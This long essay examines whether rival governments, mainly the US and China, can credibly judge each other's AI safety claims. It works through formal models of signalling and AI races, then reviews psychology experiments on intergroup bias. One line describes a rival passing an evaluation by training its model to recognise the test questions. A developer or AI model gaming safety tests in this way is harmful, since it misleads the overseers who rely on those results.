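| Makes a general pledge | 90% | 85% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Accepts an independent published test | 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Accepts a second independent test | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.87 |

For the first test, the probability that the rival is sincere and accepts is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that it is insincere and accepts is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The official's new belief that the rival is sincere is 0.24 divided by the total of 0.38, or 0.63. The pledge hardly changes the official's belief because insincere rivals make it almost as often as sincere ones.

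Refusals are also evidence. If the rival turns down the first test, the official's belief falls from 0.3 to about 0.1. If it refuses to make the pledge, belief falls from 0.3 to 0.22. That is a bigger change than making the pledge would have caused, which may be one reason governments keep issuing pledges that persuade hardly anyone.

The second test adds this much only if it is independent of the first. A rival that passed one test by training its model to recognise the questions would probably pass another with similar questions. For the same reason, the joint American and British test of Kimi K3 is weaker evidence than two separate tests would be.

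Statements alone can sometimes be informative. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders and the markets that react to them. In the model, a leader can reveal good intentions just by announcing them, because businesses then make expensive changes in the expectation of cooperation. An AI company that announced a long pause might similarly lose investors the same day. Yoder and Haynes mention that a government's stated aims may also be informative if a domestic audience would punish it for abandoning them. The companies' American customers are such an audience for the White House accord, though nobody knows how severely they would punish a breach.

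### When the rival's sincerity affects the decision

The official also has to decide what to do. Suppose each country can either race or take care, which slows it down. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival takes care | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Take care** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival will take care, taking care is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Taking care is better only if *p* is greater than two thirds. After the first test, *p* is 0.63, so the official should still race, though racing is only slightly better (2.63 to 2.53). After the second, *p* is 0.87, and taking care is better (3.49 to 2.87).

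Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other does too.

If the payoff for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from taking care, whatever the value of *p*. Even an official who is certain that the rival is sincere gets 5 by racing and only 4 by taking care. More evidence of sincerity cannot change this decision, so an official who wants both sides to take care has to change the payoffs, for example with inspections and penalties.

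This second game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2 if both race and 4 if both take care, so the game isn't zero-sum, although people often describe such races that way. In a zero-sum game, one country could gain only if the other lost.

If the countries face the same choice many times, the calculation changes, because each can stop taking care once the other stops. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of losing future cooperation can make racing unattractive. But *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that strict reciprocity also gives hostile states a strong reason to behave well, so their good behaviour reveals less about their intentions. A government may therefore have to choose between getting cooperation now and learning its rival's intentions.

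Writers on AI disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma and gives country *i* the security payoff *mᵢ* − *ψmⱼ*, where *mᵢ* is its own AI capability, *mⱼ* is its rival's and *ψ* measures the rivalry. A country that pauses alone loses the race, so both cut safety to the minimum. This payoff leaves out accidents. If *ψ* is 1, the two countries' payoffs always add to zero, and the conclusion that both countries cut safety is almost built into the formula.

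*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's-dilemma picture. It argues that people underestimate the dangers of racing and may overestimate the prize, and that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. If so, racing may not be in a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

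The United States and China may be playing several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, evidence of China's sincerity could reasonably persuade an American official to adopt a shared testing standard without persuading them to slow down.

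### Building trust in steps

In a stag hunt, two sincere countries may still race because neither trusts the other enough. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that costly signals can reassure such countries if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes set out a version with two rounds. A sincere state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. An insincere state gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 for mutual cooperation. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by *α*, so a small *α* means the first round has low stakes.

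An insincere state can cheat immediately, or behave well in the first round and cheat in the second. If it cheats immediately, it gains 2*α* from a sincere partner and nothing afterwards, because the partner now knows it is insincere. If it waits, it gains *α* and then 2 from a sincere partner, but loses *α* to an insincere one. Immediate cheating is better when *α* is greater than 2*p*, where *p* now stands for the probability that the partner is sincere.

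A sincere state that cooperates first gains 2*α* and then 2 if its partner is sincere, but loses *α* if its partner is insincere. If it holds back, it gains only *α* from a sincere partner, who then takes it for a cheat. It should therefore cooperate when *α* is less than 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*), or at any stakes if *p* is at least a half.

When *p* is 0.3, the first round therefore separates the two kinds of state if its stakes are between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second. When *p* is 0.1, its stakes have to be between 0.2 and 0.25 times those of the second. The first round's stakes must be smaller when trust is low, but if they are too small, an insincere state will cooperate at first and cheat later. The suitable range also becomes very narrow, so distrustful governments could easily miss it.

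In AI, a joint statement of principles is probably too small a step, and handing over the weights of a closed model is far too large. Letting the other side's institute run a few agreed tests on a model that is already public might be about right. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods could also be about right, if a developer with something to hide would prefer not to share those methods.

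Sincere governments also have reasons to hesitate before making promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses promises the United States could make about how it would use powerful AI, and warns that offering them might help adversaries coerce it into particular commitments.

Offensive realists doubt that a suitable step is often available. They say that frightened states will find every convincing signal too dangerous to send, while secure states will face hostile states that cooperate for show. Yoder and Haynes reply that the stakes can, in theory, always be adjusted. They add that one formal model often cited in support of the offensive realists allows only cheap talk, so it cannot show that costly signals fail. In their own laboratory test of Kydd's model, though, players cooperated less than the model predicts.

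### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

Signalling models are about intentions, but much of what CAISI publishes is about capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked in *Racing to the Precipice* what happens to safety when competitors learn each other's capabilities.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

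The model has three versions, in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *μ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, sharing information about capabilities doubles the danger. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks, so the winner is risky only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3, which means it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

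The second row is an exception. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters less. The best case is still that no team knows anything, even about itself, but no government can choose that for a technology its companies are already selling.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They gave the weaker state some chance of winning by luck, using this formula for state *i*, whose performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level:

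Pr(*i* wins) = e^(*mkᵢ*) / (e^(*mkᵢ*) + e^(*mkⱼ*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 5 and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 50.

Public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness was high. In the plotted case, the change came at *m* = 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and a leader whose rival is close gains less from cutting corners.

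If this applies to AI, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead could calm the race or inflame it. It is more likely to calm the race if the result is still uncertain, and to inflame it if the last few months will decide everything. Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Trump's remark that whoever wins "SI" wins suggests he thinks losing would be very bad, which counts as enmity in this model, but it doesn't show how much he thinks a small lead is worth.

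Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The Americans built quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four missiles to their own 40. Credible information about the real number might have prevented some of that build-up. But the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which was public and came when the two space programmes were close, sped up the American one. These cases make it plausible that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up, but they don't test the model, because the four examples were chosen to fit its four categories.

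Another version of the model covers races in which the loser can also cause a disaster. This is closer to AI, where an agent from the trailing country could do as much damage as one from the leader. Risk rises because each country's own precautions protect it less, so it has less reason to take them.

In both models, competitors infer how careful a rival will be from its payoffs and capability, and nobody makes a safety claim. The models are therefore much more useful for deciding whether to publish capability tests than for deciding whether to believe a pledge.

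### When safer technology does not reduce the risk

Sheehan would share some American safety methods with China because they could make Chinese AI safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found cases in which better safety methods increase the total risk, because the countries respond by using a more dangerous version of the technology.

In the model, two rival states gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Waiting makes later deployment safer but gives the rival a chance to win.

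In one example with low enmity, each deployment of the most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. Both states can hold back if that chance is above about 20 per cent, but both deploy it at every stage if the chance is below about 17 per cent. So a safety advance that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would make each deployment safer but raise the overall probability of disaster, because the states would stop holding back.

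The effect of sharing safety methods depends on what the countries were already deploying. If they were already deploying their riskiest systems, making those systems safer reduces the total risk. Countries are more likely to be deploying them when enmity is high, so the case for sharing may be stronger between bitter rivals than between mild ones. Sharing the kind of method Sheehan has in mind would be harmful only if it led China to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

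Stafford and colleagues also compared close races with unequal ones. A laggard with little chance of winning tends to wait. But if enmity is high and its existing technology is good enough to win, it may gamble, and the race can become safer when it catches up. Chinese laboratories, a few months behind by CAISI's estimates, could be laggards of this kind. The model does not show whether chip controls would make them give up or take more risks. Stafford and colleagues warn against using it as a general argument for widening or narrowing the gap, and think reducing enmity may work better.

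*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep to the bargain out of self-interest. China might well see such an offer as a request to stay behind, unless what it received was worth more than what it gave up.

### Shared catastrophe and the temptation to defect

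*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the danger of a shared catastrophe may not be enough alone to stop a race. In its model, when the first to deploy gains a large advantage, competitors race however large the catastrophe would be.

A shared danger restrains a country only if it believes that its own restraint could reduce the danger. Suppose that deploying a system carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 1,000 units. If the rival is certain to deploy, each country's expected loss is 100 units whichever goes first, so only the prize for winning affects the choice. But if waiting might persuade the rival to wait as well, going first adds to the danger, and the country has to weigh the expected loss against the prize.

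In some models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster, but they alone bear the risk. A government that believed this about AI would have little self-interested reason to care whether a rival's safety claims were true.

Once two countries have an agreement, each has to consider whether the other will break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the trade-off a defector faces. Defecting restarts the race and gives the defector a better chance of winning, but both countries lose the agreement's protection. If winning is valued at 100 and a catastrophe at −100, a country loses overall by defecting when this raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 10. If its chance of winning rises by 15 points instead, with the same added risk of catastrophe,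 it gains overall.

The most stable agreement is the one that gives a defector the smallest head start. Verification alone may not keep that head start small, because inspectors can report a breach without being able to stop it. An American official could reasonably believe China is sincere today and still reject an agreement that would let it race ahead next year.

### Assumed payoffs, divided governments and closed minds

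The payoffs that modellers choose can decide the answer. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, suggest that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, citing research on military casualties. In their model, a democracy responds to an autocratic rival by cutting its own safety. A Chinese modeller could assume the reverse, pointing out that security assessments are compulsory in China and voluntary in the United States. The formulas would work equally well, but the United States would now be the reckless country.

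The models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of aims. But several agencies in each country help make AI policy, and the companies have their own interests. A foreign ministry can sincerely make a promise that a laboratory has no intention of keeping, so evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other.

Even the worked example depends on numbers that officials would have to guess, so reasonable officials could disagree about how much the same test proves. The rival's acceptance of a test raised belief from 0.3 to 0.63 because the example assumed that only 20 per cent of insincere rivals would accept it. An official who thought that 60 per cent would accept, perhaps because they could cheat, should raise their belief only to 0.36.

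Other observers may never change their minds because they read every concession as a trick or a sign of weakness, as John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, tended to do with the Soviet Union. In the example, such an official thinks insincere rivals accept tests just as often as sincere ones, so the official's belief that the rival is sincere stays at 0.3 however many tests the rival accepts. An official who starts out much more suspicious, at 0.05, but accepts the original percentages would pass the two-thirds threshold after the rival accepts three independent tests.

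## Experiments on how competition changes the judgement of another group

Dulles distrusted Soviet concessions because of who was offering them. Psychologists have found milder forms of the same habit in ordinary people. In a typical experiment, all participants judge the same proposal or action, and the researchers change only which group it seems to come from. None of these experiments was about AI, and most participants were members of the public, so applying the results to officials judging safety claims is an inference.

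### The same offer from a different author

In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to drastically cut their nuclear weapons. Of those told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90 per cent said it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The share was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

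Compared with attributing the proposal to analysts, attributing it to Reagan raised support by 10 percentage points and attributing it to Gorbachev lowered support by 36, so distrust of the rival explains much more of the gap than loyalty to the president. Ross and Stillinger used the term "reactive devaluation" for rating a proposal lower because the other side made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats it as a barrier to settling disputes.

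An offer may lose some of its appeal just because the other side turns out to be willing to make it, even when the two sides are hardly enemies. During a dispute over Stanford University's investments in South Africa under apartheid, students rated the university's plan to sell those investments more highly when it was hypothetical than after the university had announced it.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues repeated the test with real peace plans from a live conflict in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when they thought the other side had written it.

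Maoz and colleagues also found the effect within one country. They attributed a proposal to the dovish Israeli government of the time. Israeli Arabs thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Jews, while Jewish hawks thought the opposite, so the two groups can't both have been right. Jewish doves did not share the hawks' view.

Outsiders who sympathise with one side also judge a proposal by who they think wrote it. The blog post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* quotes a chapter by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, who report that pro-Israeli Americans found a proposal even-handed when told that Israelis had written it, and biased towards the Palestinians when told that Palestinians had. The post criticises Kahneman and Renshon for looking only for errors that help hawks, without asking whether the same errors could help doves. That criticism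 is fair here too, because Americans liked the arms plan slightly better with Reagan's name on it, and an American official may likewise be too easy on an American laboratory.

A third study by Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on its author. For example, a suspicious reader can take a promise to test "advanced models" to mean two or three flagship models, and a friendly reader can take it to mean everything a company releases. Liu Chong's proposal that the two countries first agree on what their terms mean would make such differences less likely.

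If these results carry over to AI, officials will rate a rival's safety pledge lower than an identical pledge from an ally. Researchers could test this with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Zhipu and OpenAI both signed.

### When a discount is reasonable

It can be reasonable to rate a proposal lower because it comes from a rival. Gorbachev's advisers knew far more than a pedestrian about which missiles the Soviet Union could spare, and they had no reason to offer a deal that hurt it. A pedestrian who couldn't work out the plan's consequences could sensibly use its author as a clue to them. The experiment shows that the author's name affected how people judged the plan, but not that 44 per cent was too low.

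The discount applied to a rival's proposal should shrink once there is better evidence about the proposal itself. Suppose an official thinks that half of a rival's proposals and a fifth of neutral analysts' proposals are slanted towards the rival. An independent expert who is right nine times out of ten then examines one proposal from each and finds both fair. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the proposal is slanted falls from 50 to 10 per cent for the rival's and from 20 to about 3 per cent for the analysts'. The official is biased if they still treat the two proposals as 30 points apart, because the gap should now be about 7 points.

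The same goes for safety results. An American official has good reason to doubt a Chinese developer's account of its own tests. But if CAISI downloads the model, repeats the tests and gets the same results, it should hardly matter who ran them first.

Discounting a rival's safety claim is also a bias if the official counts every benefit to the rival as a loss. The test that Xiao says officials apply to proposals carries this risk.

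### Love of one's own side and hatred of the other

People also explain the same behaviour differently depending on who does it. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people on both sides of a conflict how much each side acted out of love for its own people and how much out of hatred for the other. They surveyed 285 American Democrats and Republicans online, 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians in person. The Americans answered questions about conflict between the parties, and the Israelis and Palestinians about the bombing of Gaza and the rockets fired from it.

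| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hatred | Other side: love | Other side: hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

People in all three samples thought their own side was motivated more by love than by hatred, and their opponents more by hatred than by love. In the American sample, each of these differences was at least 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. But the Palestinians attributed almost as much hatred as love to their own side.

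Waytz and colleagues call the pattern a bias, by which they mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error. Both sides may flatter themselves, and in a particular conflict one side may really be more hateful than the other. The surveys do show that each side describes itself much more kindly than its opponent describes it.

The researchers then asked another 498 Israelis about Palestinian motives and about peace talks. Those who attributed more hatred and less love to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23), less likely to think that an agreement would benefit both sides (−0.21) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). These correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in willingness to negotiate. The cause could also run the other way, since people who have already rejected talks may want a reason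 for doing so.

A final experiment tested a remedy on 331 Democrats and Republicans by offering half of them money for judging the other party's motives accurately. People who weren't offered money rated the other party at 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love. Those who were offered it gave ratings of 4.35 and 4.70, reversing the usual pattern.

Money improved other attitudes less. People who could earn money for correct answers were somewhat more optimistic about an agreement, by 0.24 standard deviations, but they were not significantly more willing to negotiate. They may also have changed their answers more than their beliefs, because being offered money for the right answer can suggest to people that the obvious answer is wrong. An intelligence service could try something similar by rewarding analysts for correctly forecasting what a rival does next. Rewarding them for judging motives correctly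 would be harder, because the service has no verified answers to check their judgements against.

Feeling threatened may make people judge the other side more harshly. In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) surveyed Republicans and Democrats in two studies, one of which followed people over time. Those who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more harshly but rated their own party's no differently. Because these were surveys, they can't show that the threat came first.

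These studies suggest that a reader will tend to explain a rival's safety measure as a way of hurting the reader's own country, but the same measure at home as ordinary caution. Dong's one-sided questions about Mythos fit this prediction, though one essay is only an illustration.

In the learning experiment described in *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias*, participants who saw one member of another group behave badly tended to expect the same from the rest of that group, but they didn't do this with good behaviour. With their own group, they generalised good and bad behaviour equally.

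If officials do the same, which is again an inference, DeepSeek's weak safeguards will damage the reputation of every Chinese laboratory, while GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking will help only Z.AI. Lutnick's warning about foreign AI fits the pattern, but he also had a commercial reason to give it.

### Mistaken beliefs about what the other group thinks

What a government believes a rival thinks of it also affects how it interprets the rival's claims. Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, tested the accuracy of group meta-perceptions, which are beliefs about how another group sees something one's own group has done.

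In the first experiment, 408 Democrats and Republicans read about one party trying to change a rule to the other's disadvantage, for instance by forcing a governor from the other party to disclose tax records. Some read about their own party's move and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read about the other party's move and said how much they disliked it. The researchers could then compare the estimates with the real reactions.

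People on both sides expected far more hostility than there was. The odds ratios were about 4, so if the true average were 50 on a 100-point scale, people would estimate 80. They made much the same mistake when the story mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B", so the cause was probably not a grudge against particular opponents.

Lees and Cikara then repeated the test with 536 people matched to the American population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and income. The odds ratios were now about 2, enough to turn 50 into 67. A cheaper online sample gave nearly the same results in this version, so the type of participant probably doesn't explain why the gap had shrunk. Everyone now read all five stories, whereas each person in the first experiment had read only one.

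The mistake did not appear in every case. In a study of disputes between men and women, the women overestimated how much men would object, but the men's estimates were roughly right. The women did object more than the men, so a pessimistic guess about them was more accurate. In an experiment with 499 people where a party gave up one of its own advantages, both parties predicted the other's reaction accurately. People seem to misjudge the other side's response to a hostile move more than to a generous one.

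In a survey of 212 people, those who expected more dislike from the other party were also more likely to believe that it was deliberately obstructing the process. The researchers then told some of another 1,122 people the other party's true average rating. Their belief in obstruction fell by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and by more among those whose guesses had been furthest off.

The four-point effect is small, and the researchers could not detect it a week later. Only 73 per cent of the participants answered the second survey, so the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect. The method also assumes that people report their own reactions honestly. If they understate their anger, the other side's estimates look less accurate than they are.

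The main finding has held up well elsewhere. In *The general fault in our fault lines*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries. They found the exaggerated estimates in a wide range of places, and correcting the estimates reduced suspicion. Lees and Cikara were among the paper's many authors, so the check wasn't fully independent, but the results make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to Americans.

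In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020) found a similar exaggeration when they asked about general dislike. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and followed another 2,707 over time. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes two earlier studies of Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The vast majority of both groups opposed violence, but each thought the other opposed it much less. When researchers told participants the truth, they became more opposed to violence themselves.

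All these corrections relied on a survey of what the other group thought. Nobody can poll the Politburo or the National Security Council that way, and each government doubts what its rival says about its own attitude. But officials can sometimes compare their past predictions with what happened. If they expected Beijing to reject an incident channel outright, its acceptance in September 2026 should have made them more careful with the next prediction.

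This suggests that officials judging safety claims will probably overestimate how hostile the rival is to their own country's precautions, and so find the rival's promises less believable than they should. The inference is weaker for governments than for party supporters, because governments have diplomats and spies whose job is to find out what the other side thinks.

People who make safety claims can misjudge their readers too. Kahneman and Renshon describe experiments in which people overestimated how easily others could see their feelings and intentions. Liars in a truth-telling game thought their lies were more obvious than they were, and negotiators thought the other side understood their preferences better than it did. A laboratory that knows it tests carefully may therefore publish far less detail than a foreign reader needs. This is an inference from the experiments, and laboratories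 have other reasons to publish little, including secrecy and cost.

### Why groups compete more than individuals

Governments and companies are groups, and groups tend to be less cooperative than individuals. Researchers usually show this with a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the second payoff table in the discussion of formal models. In some sessions two people play each other, and in others two small groups do, with each group agreeing on its moves. Wildschut and colleagues pooled 130 such comparisons in a meta-analysis, *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), and found that groups generally competed more in mixed-motive situations. Lees and Cikara note that people also expect encounters between groups to be more hostile than those between individuals.

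Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to fear and greed. Fear is the worry that the other side will take advantage of anyone who cooperates, and greed is the wish to take advantage of a cooperative opponent. Groups may have more of both than individuals, because their members may expect another group to be untrustworthy and can support one another in a selfish choice that each would be embarrassed to make alone.

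The payoffs from the earlier games show the difference between fear and greed as reasons to race. If the rival raced, a country got 0 for taking care and 2 for racing, so a country that expected the rival to race had reason to race out of fear. If the rival took care, a country in the stag hunt got 3 for racing and 4 for taking care, so greed gave it no reason to race. When the payoff for racing against a careful rival rose to 5, greed became a second reason to race.

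A believable claim that a rival is careful reduces fear but not greed. It may even make racing more tempting, because a slower rival is easier to beat. An experimenter can tell the two motives apart by adding a third choice, to withdraw from the game for a small, safe payment, which a frightened group should take but a greedy one should refuse.

These experiments suggest that a committee will believe a rival's safety claim less readily than its members would individually, and will be more willing to exploit the rival's caution if it does believe the claim. The comparison with governments is loose, however, because laboratory groups are typically a few people who have just met and are playing for small sums. A ministry has lawyers and records and must consider the future, and any of these might make it more cautious or more suspicious.

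### Helping one's own group without harming the other

If people competed mainly because they hated the other group, they would harm it whenever they could. Most conflicts can't show whether they would, because the same act helps one side and hurts the other. A soldier who defends a village may be protecting its people, punishing the attackers, or both.

*"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduces a game that separates these two motives. Each player belongs to one of two groups and gets some money, which the player can keep or give to either of two pools. Money in one pool helps the player's own group and has no effect on the other group. Money in the other pool helps the player's own group just as much, but also takes money from the other group.

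Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has three players and a token is worth 2 to anyone who keeps it. A token put in the helpful pool pays 1 to each member of the player's group, including the player, so the player loses 1 overall and the group as a whole gains 1. A token put in the harmful pool does the same and also costs each member of the other group 1. Since both pools have the same effect on the player and the player's group, the only reason to choose the harmful one is to leave the other group worse off.

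The players gave almost exclusively to the helpful pool. When members of a group could talk among themselves before playing, they gave more to help one another but did not do more harm. This casts more doubt on the motives that people in the Waytz surveys attributed to their opponents. If people who are generous to their own side rarely wish to hurt the other, each side is probably too quick to see hatred in its opponents.

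The groups in that game had no history, and real enemies behave worse. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm studied fans of rival football clubs and supporters of political parties. Groups of fans played against other fans of their own club, fans of a club with no special rivalry, or fans of a club they had long disliked. Hatred of the other group could play an important part, depending on how strong the enmity was and whether the conflict was about morality.

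Weisel and Böhm also changed the game so that hostile players could refuse to help the other group instead of harming it. In this version, one pool helped only the player's own group and the other helped both groups. Players who chose the first pool denied the other group a benefit that would have cost nothing extra to give. They say the role of hatred also depends on whether players can express hostility by harming the other group or by refusing to help it.

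Their second version is closer to the question of whether to share safety methods with China, as Sheehan would. An official who refuses may be giving up some safety to deny China a gain, but isn't attacking China. More hopefully, *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* found in a related experiment that people given an opportunity to help another group were less inclined to harm it.

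Someone reading a rival's safety claim can infer that a measure which helps the rival is more likely to be self-protection than an attack, though this becomes less certain as enmity grows. The United States and China have much more to quarrel about than two groups of students, and both describe part of their dispute in moral terms.

### Seeing a zero-sum contest where there isn't one

When two groups have both shared and conflicting interests, people can overlook what both sides could gain. In *Zero-Sum Bias*, Meegan (2010) found that this can happen even without an enemy. The participants were students at a university that marked work against a fixed standard, so any number of them could get a high grade. Meegan showed them the grades that most of a class had received for a presentation and asked them to predict the next one. When many students had already received high grades, the participants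 predicted more low grades, as if the number of high grades were limited.

Participants did not make the opposite mistake of predicting more high grades when many students had already done badly. Meegan concluded that people apply zero-sum thinking to things they want. Both governments want a lead in AI and neither wants an accident, so officials might treat the lead as scarce and still fail to notice that they could both avoid an accident.

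Competition makes this more likely, even when it is only imagined. *The effect of perceived interracial competition on psychological outcomes* reviews theories in which competition between groups creates a sense of threat that includes zero-sum beliefs. It adds that people who only think they are competing for resources can develop some of the same prejudices as people who really are. A government that constantly describes AI as a race could therefore strengthen zero-sum beliefs among its officials, whatever the real payoffs are.

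People who suspect another group's motives also tend to hold zero-sum beliefs, but removing the suspicion may not remove the beliefs. In the final Waytz experiment, people who saw more hatred in the other party were less likely to expect an agreement that was good for both parties. Paying participants for accuracy reversed their view of the other party's motives but did not significantly increase their expectation of such an agreement. Similarly, an American who stopped thinking that China was malicious might still think that anything good for China is bad for America.

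The way people measure a contest could have a similar effect, although none of these experiments tested it. A ranking of AI models is zero-sum because only one country can be first, whereas both countries can have fewer serious accidents. An official who sees CAISI's eight-month gap every week, but an estimate of shared accident risk only once a year, will be reminded of the competition much more often than of what both countries could lose.

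A zero-sum view is sometimes right, and it may fit parts of the military competition between the United States and China. The mistake is to apply it to the parts that aren't zero-sum. This suggests that someone who sees only the race will take a rival's proposal for joint testing as a trick to gain ground, and won't ask whether the tests would make both countries safer.

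## Experiments on shared goals, contact and reciprocal steps

People who treat every proposal from a rival as a trick might change their minds after working with the rival on something both sides need. In the best-known test of this idea, at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues set two groups of boys against each other and then tried to reconcile them (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*).

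### The Robbers Cave experiment

The camp was in Robbers Cave State Park. A teaching guide from the University of Akron describes the participants as 22 white, middle-class Protestant boys aged 11 and 12. The boys didn't know each other, and all were doing well at school and at home. Sherif and colleagues chose such boys so that nobody could blame their quarrels on old grudges or troubled families.

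In the first phase, two groups of 11 boys camped separately, and each developed its own leaders, songs and favourite places. They named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles left, so the second phase began with 20.

The second phase was a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, tent-pitching and other contests. The winning group would get a trophy, medals and a four-bladed knife for each boy, and the losers nothing, so the contest was zero-sum. The boys were trading insults before the first game started. After losing a tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. Each group then raided the other's cabin, and when the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers stole the prizes. By the end, neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

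The rivalry even affected how the boys judged time. One tug-of-war went on for 48 minutes after both teams had sat down and dug in their heels. The next day, the median estimate was 30 minutes among the Eagles, who had nearly won, and an hour among the Rattlers, who had nearly lost. Every Rattler's estimate was higher than every Eagle's.

In the third phase, the staff first tried simple contact, bringing the groups together seven times over two days without a task that required both groups. The boys watched films, set off Fourth of July firecrackers and ate in the same hall. They kept to their own groups and shouted insults, and the seventh meeting, a lunch, ended in a food fight.

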